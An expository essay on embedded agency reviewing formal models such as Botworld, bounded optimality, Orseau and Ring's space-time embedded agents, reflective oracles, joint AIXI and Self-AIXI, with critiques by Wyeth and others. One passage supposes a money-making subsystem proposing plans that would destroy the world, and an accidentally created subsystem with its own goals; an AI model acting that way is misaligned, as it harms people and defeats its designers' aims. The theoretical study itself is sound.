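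AIXI is a mathematical model of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand how he works. They want to understand Emmy in the same way, but four things complicate her situation. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. These complications overlap. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is might contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her output channel is.

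### When the environment is not a function of the action

Without fixed channels, the environment is no longer a function of the action. In the separate model, the environment function is defined even for actions the agent never takes, so the agent can calculate a value f(a) for each action a and choose arg max f(a).

In an embedded model, the world can be a program U that takes no input. Partway through, U runs the agent's program A, obtains an action, and continues. Since A has only one output and U only one result, nothing in U specifies what the result would have been if A had returned something else. There is therefore no function f from actions to results for the agent to maximise. Demski and Garrabrant describe trying to maximise anyway as a type error, a programmer's term for supplying one kind of object where another is required.

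Suppose, for example, that two robots run the same program A, which returns 1 to press a button and 0 to leave it alone. Pressing costs a robot 1 point and gives the other robot 2 points. The first robot's score is then

U = 2·A() − A()

where the first A() is the other robot's action and the second is its own. To get a function of the action, we have to replace A() with a variable, and there is more than one way to do so. If we replace only the first robot's own action, we get f(a) = 2·A() − a, and the best action is 0. If we replace both, we get f(a) = 2a − a = a, and the best action is 1. The two functions give the same score for the action that the robots really take and differ only on the other one, so watching what happens cannot show which function to use.

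*Embedded Agency* also describes a problem that doesn't come from copies, in which an agent takes five dollars when it could have had ten, because of a proof about its own behaviour.

### Being small, changeable and made of parts

Emmy is too small for the realizability assumption to hold. A complete model of her world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is, so she cannot store the world model. In *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant list several problems that can result, including beliefs that swing back and forth forever.

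Suppose an agent watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time. It starts with equal odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the agent favours two thirds by 1,024 to 1, and whenever tails are ten ahead, it favours one third by the same odds. If the tossing never stops, both will happen infinitely often.

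Emmy might also have the right hypothesis but be unable to use it. She could know the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. To update on an observation, a Bayesian agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis made the observation, and Emmy often can't calculate that. Researchers use the term *logical uncertainty* for uncertainty about what follows from a hypothesis, as opposed to whether the hypothesis is true.

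More computing power would not remove every difficulty. *Embedded World-Models* gives the example of a map that shows the final route of a road still under construction. If the builders see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, every possible map is wrong. A map outside the world would not have this problem, because the builders would never see it.

An agent that can improve itself cannot assume, as AIXI does, that it will always choose by the same rule. Emmy can alter the program that makes her choices or build a more intelligent successor. She designs the successor, but she cannot check all its decisions in advance because she would have to be as capable as it is. She might instead try to prove that its reasoning is trustworthy, but Löb's theorem implies that a consistent reasoner cannot fully trust more powerful reasoning systems in this way.

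Alexei can also treat himself as an indivisible atom. AIXI is even further removed from the world, because it is uncomputable while its environments are computable. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that it is made of a more powerful sort of stuff. Emmy's parts are ordinary parts of the world, and they can work against each other. If she wants to save the world and assigns a subsystem to make money, it may suggest plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. She might also create a subsystem with its own goals by accident when she searches a large space of programs for one that performs well.

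### Botworld

In 2014, Soares and Benja Fallenstein built Botworld, a toy world for studying agents that modify themselves. MIRI's announcement, *New Report*, describes it as a cellular automaton, a grid that changes step by step under fixed rules. Robots move around the grid, and their programs are part of its state, so one robot can inspect another's program. A game can therefore reward a robot for the program it contains as well as for what it does. For example, a robot might deliver a valuable item only if it finds that another robot has replaced its own program with one that never acts.

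Soares explained in *Exploring Botworld* that he wanted Botworld to be a concrete setting for complex agents in simple games, where researchers could study how a given design handles a given situation. He did not intend it for programming competitions. A later survey of test worlds, *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, calls Botworld useful but "pretty complex". It also considers Conway's Game of Life, which has extremely simple rules but would take too much work to set up by hand for a particular dilemma.

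Botworld avoids the hardest part of Soares's first question. Its rules specify which part of the grid is a robot and where the robot's program is, so nobody has to define what it means for a world to embed an algorithm. Botworld can reveal flaws in a particular design, but the real world has no such rules for identifying an agent and its program.

### Does this ask for too much?

Cole Wyeth argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) that MIRI's researchers have set "a very high bar" for a theory of embedded agency. A rigorous theory would have to describe an agent that runs efficiently on limited hardware, which would make it a theory of how to design superintelligence. A complete theory would be something like the best program for a particular machine, or for machines of every size, and even an approximate version would seem to solve AI in practice. To show how hard this is, he mentions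 methods for handling uncertain calculations that outperform every reasonably fast rule of thumb but are far too slow to use.

Demski and Garrabrant partly anticipated this objection in *Embedded World-Models*, where they say that the answers they want "don't need to run". They compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist whose abstract model a programmer dismisses as too slow. The theorist replies that the aim is to understand something that also matters for programs people do run. This reply answers the demand for an efficient program, but not the whole objection. Emmy's small size is one of the four complications, and a theory of how she should reason must include an account of what it means to use limited resources well, even if nobody ever runs the theory.

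The objection is much weaker when applied to the missing channels. Even if the two robots with buttons had unlimited computing power, there would be no single function from actions to scores. Wyeth agrees that some problems of embedding, such as the possibility that the environment corrupts an agent's source code, have nothing to do with limited computing power. He therefore works on what may be an easier question, how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act.

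He admits that this question may not have a definite answer. Every agent in a universe with limited computing power is itself limited, so the result could be a "theory of nothing". One could give the agent and its environment more and more power and see what the agent's behaviour approaches, but that might depend on how quickly each of them grows. Even so, Wyeth's series *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes to state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously, and he expects that many can be repaired without abandoning the theory. Wyeth and Hutter's work on embeddedness failures is part of that project.

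In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth goes further and questions whether there is a single theory to find. He compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles but many different mechanisms, and sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited resources. One commenter replied that flaws in a theory usually point to a better one, and that a comprehensive theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth answered that any clean theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition is not evidence that such a theory exists. He seems right about that, though his analogy doesn't show that no such theory exists either. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* is more pessimistic and thinks that taking embeddedness seriously will make theories of this general type "irrelevant or useless".

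Wyeth also suggests, in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), that objections about embedding may matter less for current AI progress. AI is speeding up its own development mainly by helping with software engineering, rather than by rewriting its own reasoning and proving the new version trustworthy, so Löb's theorem has not been the obstacle some people expected. This argument applies mostly to self-improvement, and Wyeth remains unsure whether a trained system would keep pursuing reward if it came to see itself as a physical object and its rewards as part of physics. He thinks his confusion may be related to embedded agency, but he is not confident that this is the right way to frame it.

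## The case for choosing a program instead of an action

Wyeth objects that a full theory of embedded agency would have to identify something like the best program for a particular machine. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian proposed finding such a program as the goal of AI research. They argued that designers control an agent's actions only through its program, so a standard of rationality for agents should apply to programs, and some program should be able to meet it.

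### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian compare four definitions of rationality. A *perfectly rational* agent takes the best action at every instant, given what it knows. Working out the best action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can be calculatively rational and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

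*Metalevel rationality* takes into account the time and computing power that thinking uses. For each decision, the agent carries out whichever calculations lead to the best result. In chess, for example, it examines the most informative positions before the clock runs out. But working out which calculations are worth doing is itself a calculation, often a harder one than the original problem.

The fourth definition is *bounded optimality*, which applies to the whole program instead of to single decisions. For a machine M and a set of environments E with known probabilities, a bounded-optimal program is

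l* = arg max(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E)

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run and V is the program's expected score. Perfect rationality uses the same formula but takes the maximum over all agent functions, including those that no program on M implements. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest score. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, Russell and Subramanian write that they are "not yet ready to announce" which program that is.

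The best program need not contain a description of its goals or deliberate at all, and it may be ugly. Russell and Subramanian mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should admit PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

Choosing among programs can change which behaviour is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate.

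### Three programs and a deadline

Suppose a machine can run three programs that answer the same question. They take 1, 4 and 10 steps, and their answers are right with probability 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. A right answer is worth 1 point if it arrives by the deadline, and anything else is worth nothing.

If the deadline is equally likely to fall on any step from 1 to 10, the 4-step program finishes in time in 7 cases out of 10, so its value is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The 10-step program finishes only if the deadline falls on the last step, so its value is 0.095. The 1-step program always finishes and is the best of the three, at 0.6. If the deadline can't fall before step 4, the 4-step program also always finishes and becomes the best.

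| Timing | 1-step | 4-step | 10-step | 1-step, then 4-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline uniform on 1 to 10 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.095 | 0.72 |
| Deadline uniform on 4 to 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Deadline known to be step 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| No deadline, each step costs 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The last column is for a program that runs the 1-step procedure, then the 4-step one, and gives the best answer it has when a signal marks the deadline. In the first row, it beats all three single programs because it has a rough answer ready from step 1 and a better one from step 5. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is always enough when the deadline is known or when each step of delay lowers an answer's value by the same amount. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of procedures can do better, and they give algorithms for finding the best sequence.

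They tested this on a simulated mail sorter that reads zip codes with neural networks. It has to sort or reject each letter before the next one arrives, and it can't predict when that will be. Given 40 networks with different running times, the best sequence of networks scored about 7 percent higher than the best single network at the most productive sorting speed, about six letters a minute. The sequence needed no extra computing power, and its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

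### Allowing a constant factor

The best program can change when someone upgrades the machine. If the machine in the example becomes twice as fast, the 4-step program takes only 2 of the old steps. In the first row of the table, its value rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is higher than the 1-step program's value. This sensitivity makes it hard to prove general theorems about the standard.

Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same in a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets it if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

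V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here kM is M made k times faster, and V* is the program's lowest score across environments of complexity n. The program needs only a faster machine to match every rival's worst-case score in all sufficiently complex environments. The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is the special case in which only correct answers get points, and faster correct answers get more.

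Russell and Subramanian also prove that a designer doesn't need to know the deadline if the machine is made four times as fast. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 step, then the best for 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, and runs them one after another. Suppose the real deadline is t. The first program designed for a deadline of at least t has a deadline of less than 2t. Running it and all the programs before it takes less than twice that program's deadline, and so less than 4t steps, which the faster machine can complete in time t.

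With the three programs above, the list for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps is the 1-step program twice, the 4-step program twice, and the 10-step program once. Running the whole list takes 20 steps on the old machine. The new machine finishes it in the time the old one takes for 5 steps. If the programs on the list are only asymptotically optimal, and each needs a machine up to k times faster, the total speedup needed is 4k.

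The proof assumes that someone has already found a good program for each fixed deadline, and finding one is usually the hard part. The combined program also needs a way to determine when to stop. A signal at the deadline is enough, but if each unit of delay lowers utility by the same amount, the designer must specify the quality at which the program should give its answer.

### Moving the program into the world

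So far, the machine M has been outside the environment, so nothing that happens in the mail room can rewrite the sorter's program or slow its processor. Orseau and Ring dropped this assumption in stages, starting from a combination of bounded optimality and the Legg–Hutter measure.

Their first agent can rewrite itself, but only within fixed limits on time and memory. At each step, its policy πₜ reads the latest observation and produces an action aₜ and a new policy πₜ₊₁ for the next step. If it runs out of time, the machine uses default values. The policy doesn't receive the full history, so the agent has to write anything it wants to remember into its own next version. If h is the history so far, the agent's value is

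V(πₜ, h) = Σ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁) πₜ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁) · Σ(oₜ) ρ(oₜ | h, aₜ) · [γₜ u(h aₜ oₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, h aₜ oₜ)]

The first sum covers what the agent might do to the world and to itself, and the second covers what it might observe. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each observation, u is the utility of the history, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial policy π₁ with the highest value, so the designer credits it both for acting well and for turning itself into something better.

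In the second stage, the environment can rewrite the agent. The agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines what that policy will be. It might keep the proposal, damage it, or replace it with an upgrade written by human engineers. The agent no longer needs a separate channel for observations, because the environment can write them directly into the agent's code. Orseau and Ring call this agent *space-embedded*. It still has unlimited computing power, since an outside device runs its code and returns the result instantly.

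An environment that can read the agent's code can also discriminate against it. For any agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1 forever. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. In the separate model, by contrast, two programs that always act alike must get the same score.

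In the third stage, the environment also runs the agent. Orseau and Ring replace the outside device with a second distribution, which describes how the environment carries out the agent's computation. They then merge the two distributions, so that a single step of ρ covers both the agent's thinking and the environment's response. Only a sequence of policies remains, and the value of a *space-time embedded* agent is

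V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The best agent is the π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among those of at most L bits.

There is no longer a time limit because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. A length limit L is still necessary for π₁, since otherwise the best initial policy might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret L as the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. It doesn't apply to later policies because the environment produces those, and the agent may grow far beyond L bits or shrink to nothing.

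### The agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life. The initial policy is a pattern of cells in a small square, and the cells outside the square can start in any state. One part of the pattern is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart keeps its shape and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the square and destroy the heart.

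If an unprotected heart has a 10 percent chance of being hit at each step, it will last 10 steps on average. A design that uses some of its bits for a shield and cuts the risk to 1 percent will last 100 steps on average, so it has a higher value. With enough bits, the best pattern might detect gliders, learn where they come from and move out of their way. The pattern doesn't have to represent the goal of protecting the heart, which exists only in the utility function that the designers use to compare patterns.

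The agent's boundary can also change. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and after the first steps no clear line may separate the agent from the rest of the grid. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest treating the later πₜ as a window on whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which can be all of it. For example, the utility could be the number of live cells in the whole grid. This gives Dai something that AIXI's rewards could not, a goal about the state of the world instead of the agent's percepts.

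No program can calculate these values exactly if ρ is a universal mixture over all environments, so the definition is uncomputable. The agent it picks out can still run, because there are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits, one of them must have the highest value, and the environment can run any of them. Orseau and Ring make this point about their first agent, and it holds for the last one too. As with the table of AIXI's first moves, we know the right string exists but have no method for finding it.

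### When the agent chooses its successor

Orseau and Ring leave the choice of π₁ to the programmers. They don't specify how an agent should reason about itself, because the program with the highest value will do so as much as is useful in its environment. But an agent that can rewrite itself faces the same choice as its programmers each time it considers a new version of itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies what happens when the agent tries to make that choice by proof.

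Suppose an agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent acts on a suggestion only after checking that its proof is valid. To approve a suggestion that it become a slightly different agent of the same type, the agent has to show that whatever its successor proves will be true. If both use the same proof system, that system would have to prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system of this kind can do. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory therefore can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself in this way.

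Simply telling the agent to trust its successors leads to a different failure. Suppose its goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that couldn't trust its successor would have pressed the button immediately, so they warn that any solution to the problem of trusting successors must also avoid procrastination.

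One partial solution is a hierarchy of proof systems in which each system can prove the one below it sound. An agent that starts at the seventh level can approve seven rewrites and then has to stop. Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems that removes this limit, but each proves the next sound only for a restricted class of statements. If the environment is computable, that class includes claims such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". These difficulties show that a program can't simply apply the designers' way of choosing to itself. The definition can still be right, because it never required the best program to justify itself by proof.

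### Where the probabilities come from

Soares objects that Orseau and Ring's definition needs a ready-made distribution of beliefs, here ρ. Orseau and Ring largely concede this, writing that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in. They suggest starting with a universal mixture and biasing it with everything we know.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) offers a fuller reply by specifying ρ. Each policy becomes a "mind-state", a detailed snapshot of a brain. A randomly chosen program outputs a sequence of mind-states, and shorter programs are more likely to be chosen, as in the universal prior. The agent knows its present mind-state but not where in the sequence it occurs. It discards every program whose output doesn't contain that state, reweights the others, and uses them to predict what else is in the sequence.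 The agent needs no separate list of beliefs because everything it knows is in its present state.

This procedure would favour worlds with simple physical laws. Leuenberger puts the memory capacity of a human brain at a petabyte or more, so a program that listed a brain's contents would be enormous. It should take far fewer bits to state the laws of physics, generate a universe from them, and specify the brain's location in it.

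Leuenberger's proposal shows that the missing distribution can at least be defined, but it again requires an arbitrary choice of universal machine. It also has the problem Demski and Garrabrant raised about worlds that compute the agent. The program determines the whole sequence, so it doesn't specify what would follow from a candidate for π₁ that the programmer is not going to write. Leuenberger expects readers to accept this as they accept the ordinary paradox of free will.

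*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) contains a more practical objection. Hibbard calls the framework elegant and grants that it can express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent might evolve. But an agent in the separate model can estimate its environment from its past observations, while Orseau and Ring's final equation makes no assumptions about observations. Hibbard concludes that it provides no way to calculate ρ, so it can't be the basis of a solution. He prefers an agent that learns a model of its own performance, using quantities it can compute.

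The best answer to Hibbard is that the program does the learning, while the designers only choose the program. Observations still exist in the final model as changes the environment makes to the agent's code, and a good program will learn from them. A pattern that dodges gliders has to learn something about gliders, even though the value equation doesn't describe how. Only the designers need ρ, to decide which program to start. They can get what they need for a mail sorter by timing letters, but for an agent meant to cope with the whole world, they would need a usable ρ before writing any code, and Hibbard's objection stands on that point.

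### Does the definition assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the final model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it assumes so little that they are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence". Wyeth explains this worry at more length in *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*. It is a follow-up to *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, which groups bounded optimality and its relatives as "agent theory".

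Wyeth argues that a good theory shouldn't depend on arbitrary details. For instance, changing the number of symbols on a Turing machine's tape doesn't affect which functions are computable. But the best string of bits to write on the tape probably depends on the machine, and the best pattern in the Game of Life would probably be different again. He extends the criticism to Russell's framework, since the best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system. He doesn't expect a general guarantee that such an agent would learn to do well in our universe, because the strongest agent overall might not work here at all.

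He also knows of no algorithms inspired by these theories. Evolving agents in a physics simulator could count as an approximation, but he thinks such methods have fallen well behind the state of the art. A simulator also never matches the real world exactly.

Asymptotic bounded optimality solves a small part of this problem. It tolerates differences in speed or memory, but not a different operating system or different physics. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will be fairly stable as long as the machine is neither tiny nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions. Another option is to assume more about the environment. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski and colleagues assume that it is computationally universal, meaning it can simulate any algorithm. They can work with whichever such system is most convenient, because all of them can simulate one another. But a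 simulation may be slow and take up a lot of room, so the best pattern for one universal world could still be a poor choice in another.

A stronger reply is that dependence on the machine is less of a defect here than for AIXI. The universal machine in AIXI's prior is a convention, and nothing in the world makes one choice correct. M, by contrast, is the computer that will run the program. A designer can look up its speed and memory, and we should expect the best program to depend on them.

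This answers the objection that the definition is arbitrary, but not the objection that it is uninformative. Russell and Subramanian's formula is nearly as bare as Orseau and Ring's until someone specifies a machine and a task. Once Russell and Subramanian had specified both for the mail sorter, they could calculate which sequence of networks to use and how much it would gain. Orseau and Ring have no comparable result for an agent run by its environment. Their closest example is the heart, and they don't describe a pattern that would keep it alive.

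## The case for agents that predict themselves

In Orseau and Ring's model, designers outside the world choose the agent's program, and the model doesn't specify how that program reasons. Other researchers have kept AIXI's way of reasoning but changed what its hypotheses predict. AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts and take the agent's actions as given. If they also predicted the actions, the agent would be learning about itself too. The difficulty is finding a set of hypotheses large enough to include an agent that considers all of them.

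### Joint AIXI

The most direct approach is to apply the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. Each of its hypotheses is a program that prints the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If M(x) is the prior probability that the sequence begins with x, joint AIXI's probability for the next percept is

M(e | history, a) = M(history, a, e) / M(history, a)

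It then uses these probabilities to plan ahead, as AIXI does. Wyeth recalls being convinced years ago that this idea had solved the problem.

Joint AIXI learns from its own actions. AIXI discards a program that prints a wrong percept, while joint AIXI also discards a program that prints an action the agent didn't take. Suppose two programs have equal weight, one in which the agent presses a button and a lamp comes on, and another in which it leaves the button alone and the lamp stays dark. Pressing the button rules out the second program, so the agent expects light if it presses, even if neither program contains a wire from the button to the lamp. Choosing actions based on such expectations is a form of evidential decision theory.

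But joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, are harder to compute than anything its programs can output, so realizability fails. Because Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions, they studied the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

In their test environment, every action is 0 or 1, and the reward equals the action. Using an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence, they prove that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward infinitely often falls below some fixed level less than 1. If that level were 0.9, a hundred such drops would reduce the probability of the whole run of correct rewards to less than 0.00003, and further drops would push it towards zero. AIXI does not have this problem, because a short program that copies the action stays in its mixture whatever the actions are.

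Normalising the probabilities helps. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1. *Normalising* means dividing both by their sum. If the correct reward has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, with 0.3 missing, dividing by 0.7 gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to certainty in every deterministic computable environment, whoever picks the actions. Together, the two results show that on the bad sequence, joint AIXI keeps giving substantial probability to the sequence ending, rather than to the wrong reward.

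It is still unclear how much either result matters in practice. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but that question is open. The negative result depends on the adversary, but Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

### Why the agent can't just be added to the list

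If an agent's hypotheses leave out the agent itself, the obvious fix is to add it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show why this is difficult. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies the other is using, its best response is also one of these policies, so each player's hypotheses include the policy the other actually uses. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

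Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, means the best response is no longer on the list. If the first player's new best response is added, the second player's beliefs and best response change, so that response has to be added too. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of policies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

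### Reflective oracles

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general. A halting oracle, for instance, tells whether any given ordinary program halts. But it can't do the same for programs that use the halting oracle itself. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this hierarchy in 2015 with the *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle.

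Each question is whether a program T, given an input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than a number p. If the probability of a 1 is above p, the oracle must answer yes. If the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p, it must answer no. In all other cases it may give either answer or choose at random.

Random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so either fixed answer is wrong.

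Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes, but then 1 − q is 0. If 1 − q is below one half, the oracle must always answer no, but then 1 − q is 1. The only consistent value is therefore q = 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer by flipping a coin. If the program asked about 0.7 instead of one half, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 percent of the time.

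The rules can allow an oracle to answer the same question in several ways. Suppose a program follows the oracle's prediction, outputting 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or choose by tossing a fair coin, and each is consistent with the rules. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and agents that rely on different ones may behave differently.

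The oracle also has some freedom with programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. Its answers can switch from yes to no anywhere between those values, which amounts to dividing the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gave no method for constructing one. Leike and colleagues found a method, which lists all possible questions and searches through partial oracles that answer the first k of them to a limited precision. A computer can check a partial oracle for contradictions by running the programs in those questions for k steps. If it passes, the search extends it to one more question. If no extension passes, the search backs up and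 tries another partial oracle. Each level has finitely many options, so the search backs up to it only finitely often, and the answers at that level eventually settle. At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit-computable.

A reflective oracle therefore can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about that program, instead of asking for it, and then do the opposite with certainty. The oracle's coin flips hide just enough information to prevent this.

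### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective AIXI* considers every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can generate. Its weighted mixture of these environments is itself something such a program can generate, and so is its choice of action. To choose between actions α and β, whose values lie between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

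and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, the oracle answers yes, and the agent takes α. If the two are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses, unlike those of ordinary AIXI, therefore include environments that contain other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Because a limit-computable oracle exists, reflective AIXI also has an anytime algorithm. Ordinary AIXI is known to have one only if a small error is allowed.

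Leike and colleagues apply the construction to games. If the agents know the rules, programs with the oracle can run policies that form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each policy is a best response to the others. If the agents know they are playing an infinitely repeated game with other Bayesian agents but have to learn the others' policies, an older theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer implies that the agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

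They may not if they also have to learn what game they are in. In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose dogmatic priors, like the ones described earlier, make player 1 repeat heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always show heads. Player 1 then wins two thirds of the rounds. Each player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither does because each expects that deviating would lead to hell.

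Leike and colleagues avoid this result with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its current weight, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. If every agent does this, they approach a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable multi-agent environment. They still don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise.

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor developed the mathematics further in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which includes a new result about an agent that also predicts its own policy. Reflective AIXI has accurate hypotheses about equally powerful agents, but it still treats its own actions as coming from outside the environment.

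### Self-AIXI and the two islands

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, *Self-AIXI*, in 2023. It has a mixture of environments, which it updates on percepts, and a separate mixture of policies, which it updates on its own actions. It uses the policy mixture to forecast its later actions and picks the action that is best given that forecast, rather than planning its whole future.

This can gradually add up to long-range planning. Once the agent has learned that it always makes the best immediate choice, it will predict that it will do the same at the next step. Using that prediction to pick the best action now amounts to planning two steps ahead. When the agent learns to predict this two-step planning, it is in effect planning three steps ahead, and so on.

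Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's policy mixture includes its own policy. They gave no example where this holds, but the 2025 grain-of-truth paper shows that reflective oracles provide one. The second is that the agent doesn't seriously misjudge its future behaviour after an action it would not normally take. Wyeth thinks this nearly assumes the conclusion. He illustrates the difficulty with the "sink or swim" problem, which he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor.

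An agent on one island would like to be on another. It can swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that plans both steps will jump in and swim. Self-AIXI instead has to predict what it would do in the water. If it gives itself only a 40 percent chance of swimming, the expected value of jumping is 0.4, less than the value of staying, so it stays on the first island and never finds out that it would have swum.

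Planning two steps ahead solves this version, but the problem returns if the swim is longer and requires more good choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, proves that every fixed planning depth can fail in this way. For some universal machine and some computable environment, the agent never converges to the best response, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that all reasonable sets of hypotheses would satisfy their assumption. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes doesn't need the assumption.

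### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth nevertheless prefers to plan only one step ahead, because an agent that plans its whole future assumes that it will carry out the plan. That assumption is false if damage to its hardware may change its actions. His *self-reflective AIXI* uses a single mixture over joint sequences of actions and percepts, which programs with a reflective oracle generate. It can learn from experience that its actions sometimes go wrong, but it may also distrust itself without good reason, as on the islands.

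With reflective oracles, using one mixture instead of Self-AIXI's two affects the agent's initial beliefs but not what it can learn, because each version gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. An agent that starts out treating itself as separate from its environment can learn that it is embedded, and vice versa.

Wyeth also tried to show that a modest amount of self-trust is enough for good behaviour. His theorem stated that, in deterministic environments, an agent will act almost optimally if it is sufficiently confident that it is a self-reflective AIXI in its actual environment. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take and the proof doesn't account for this.

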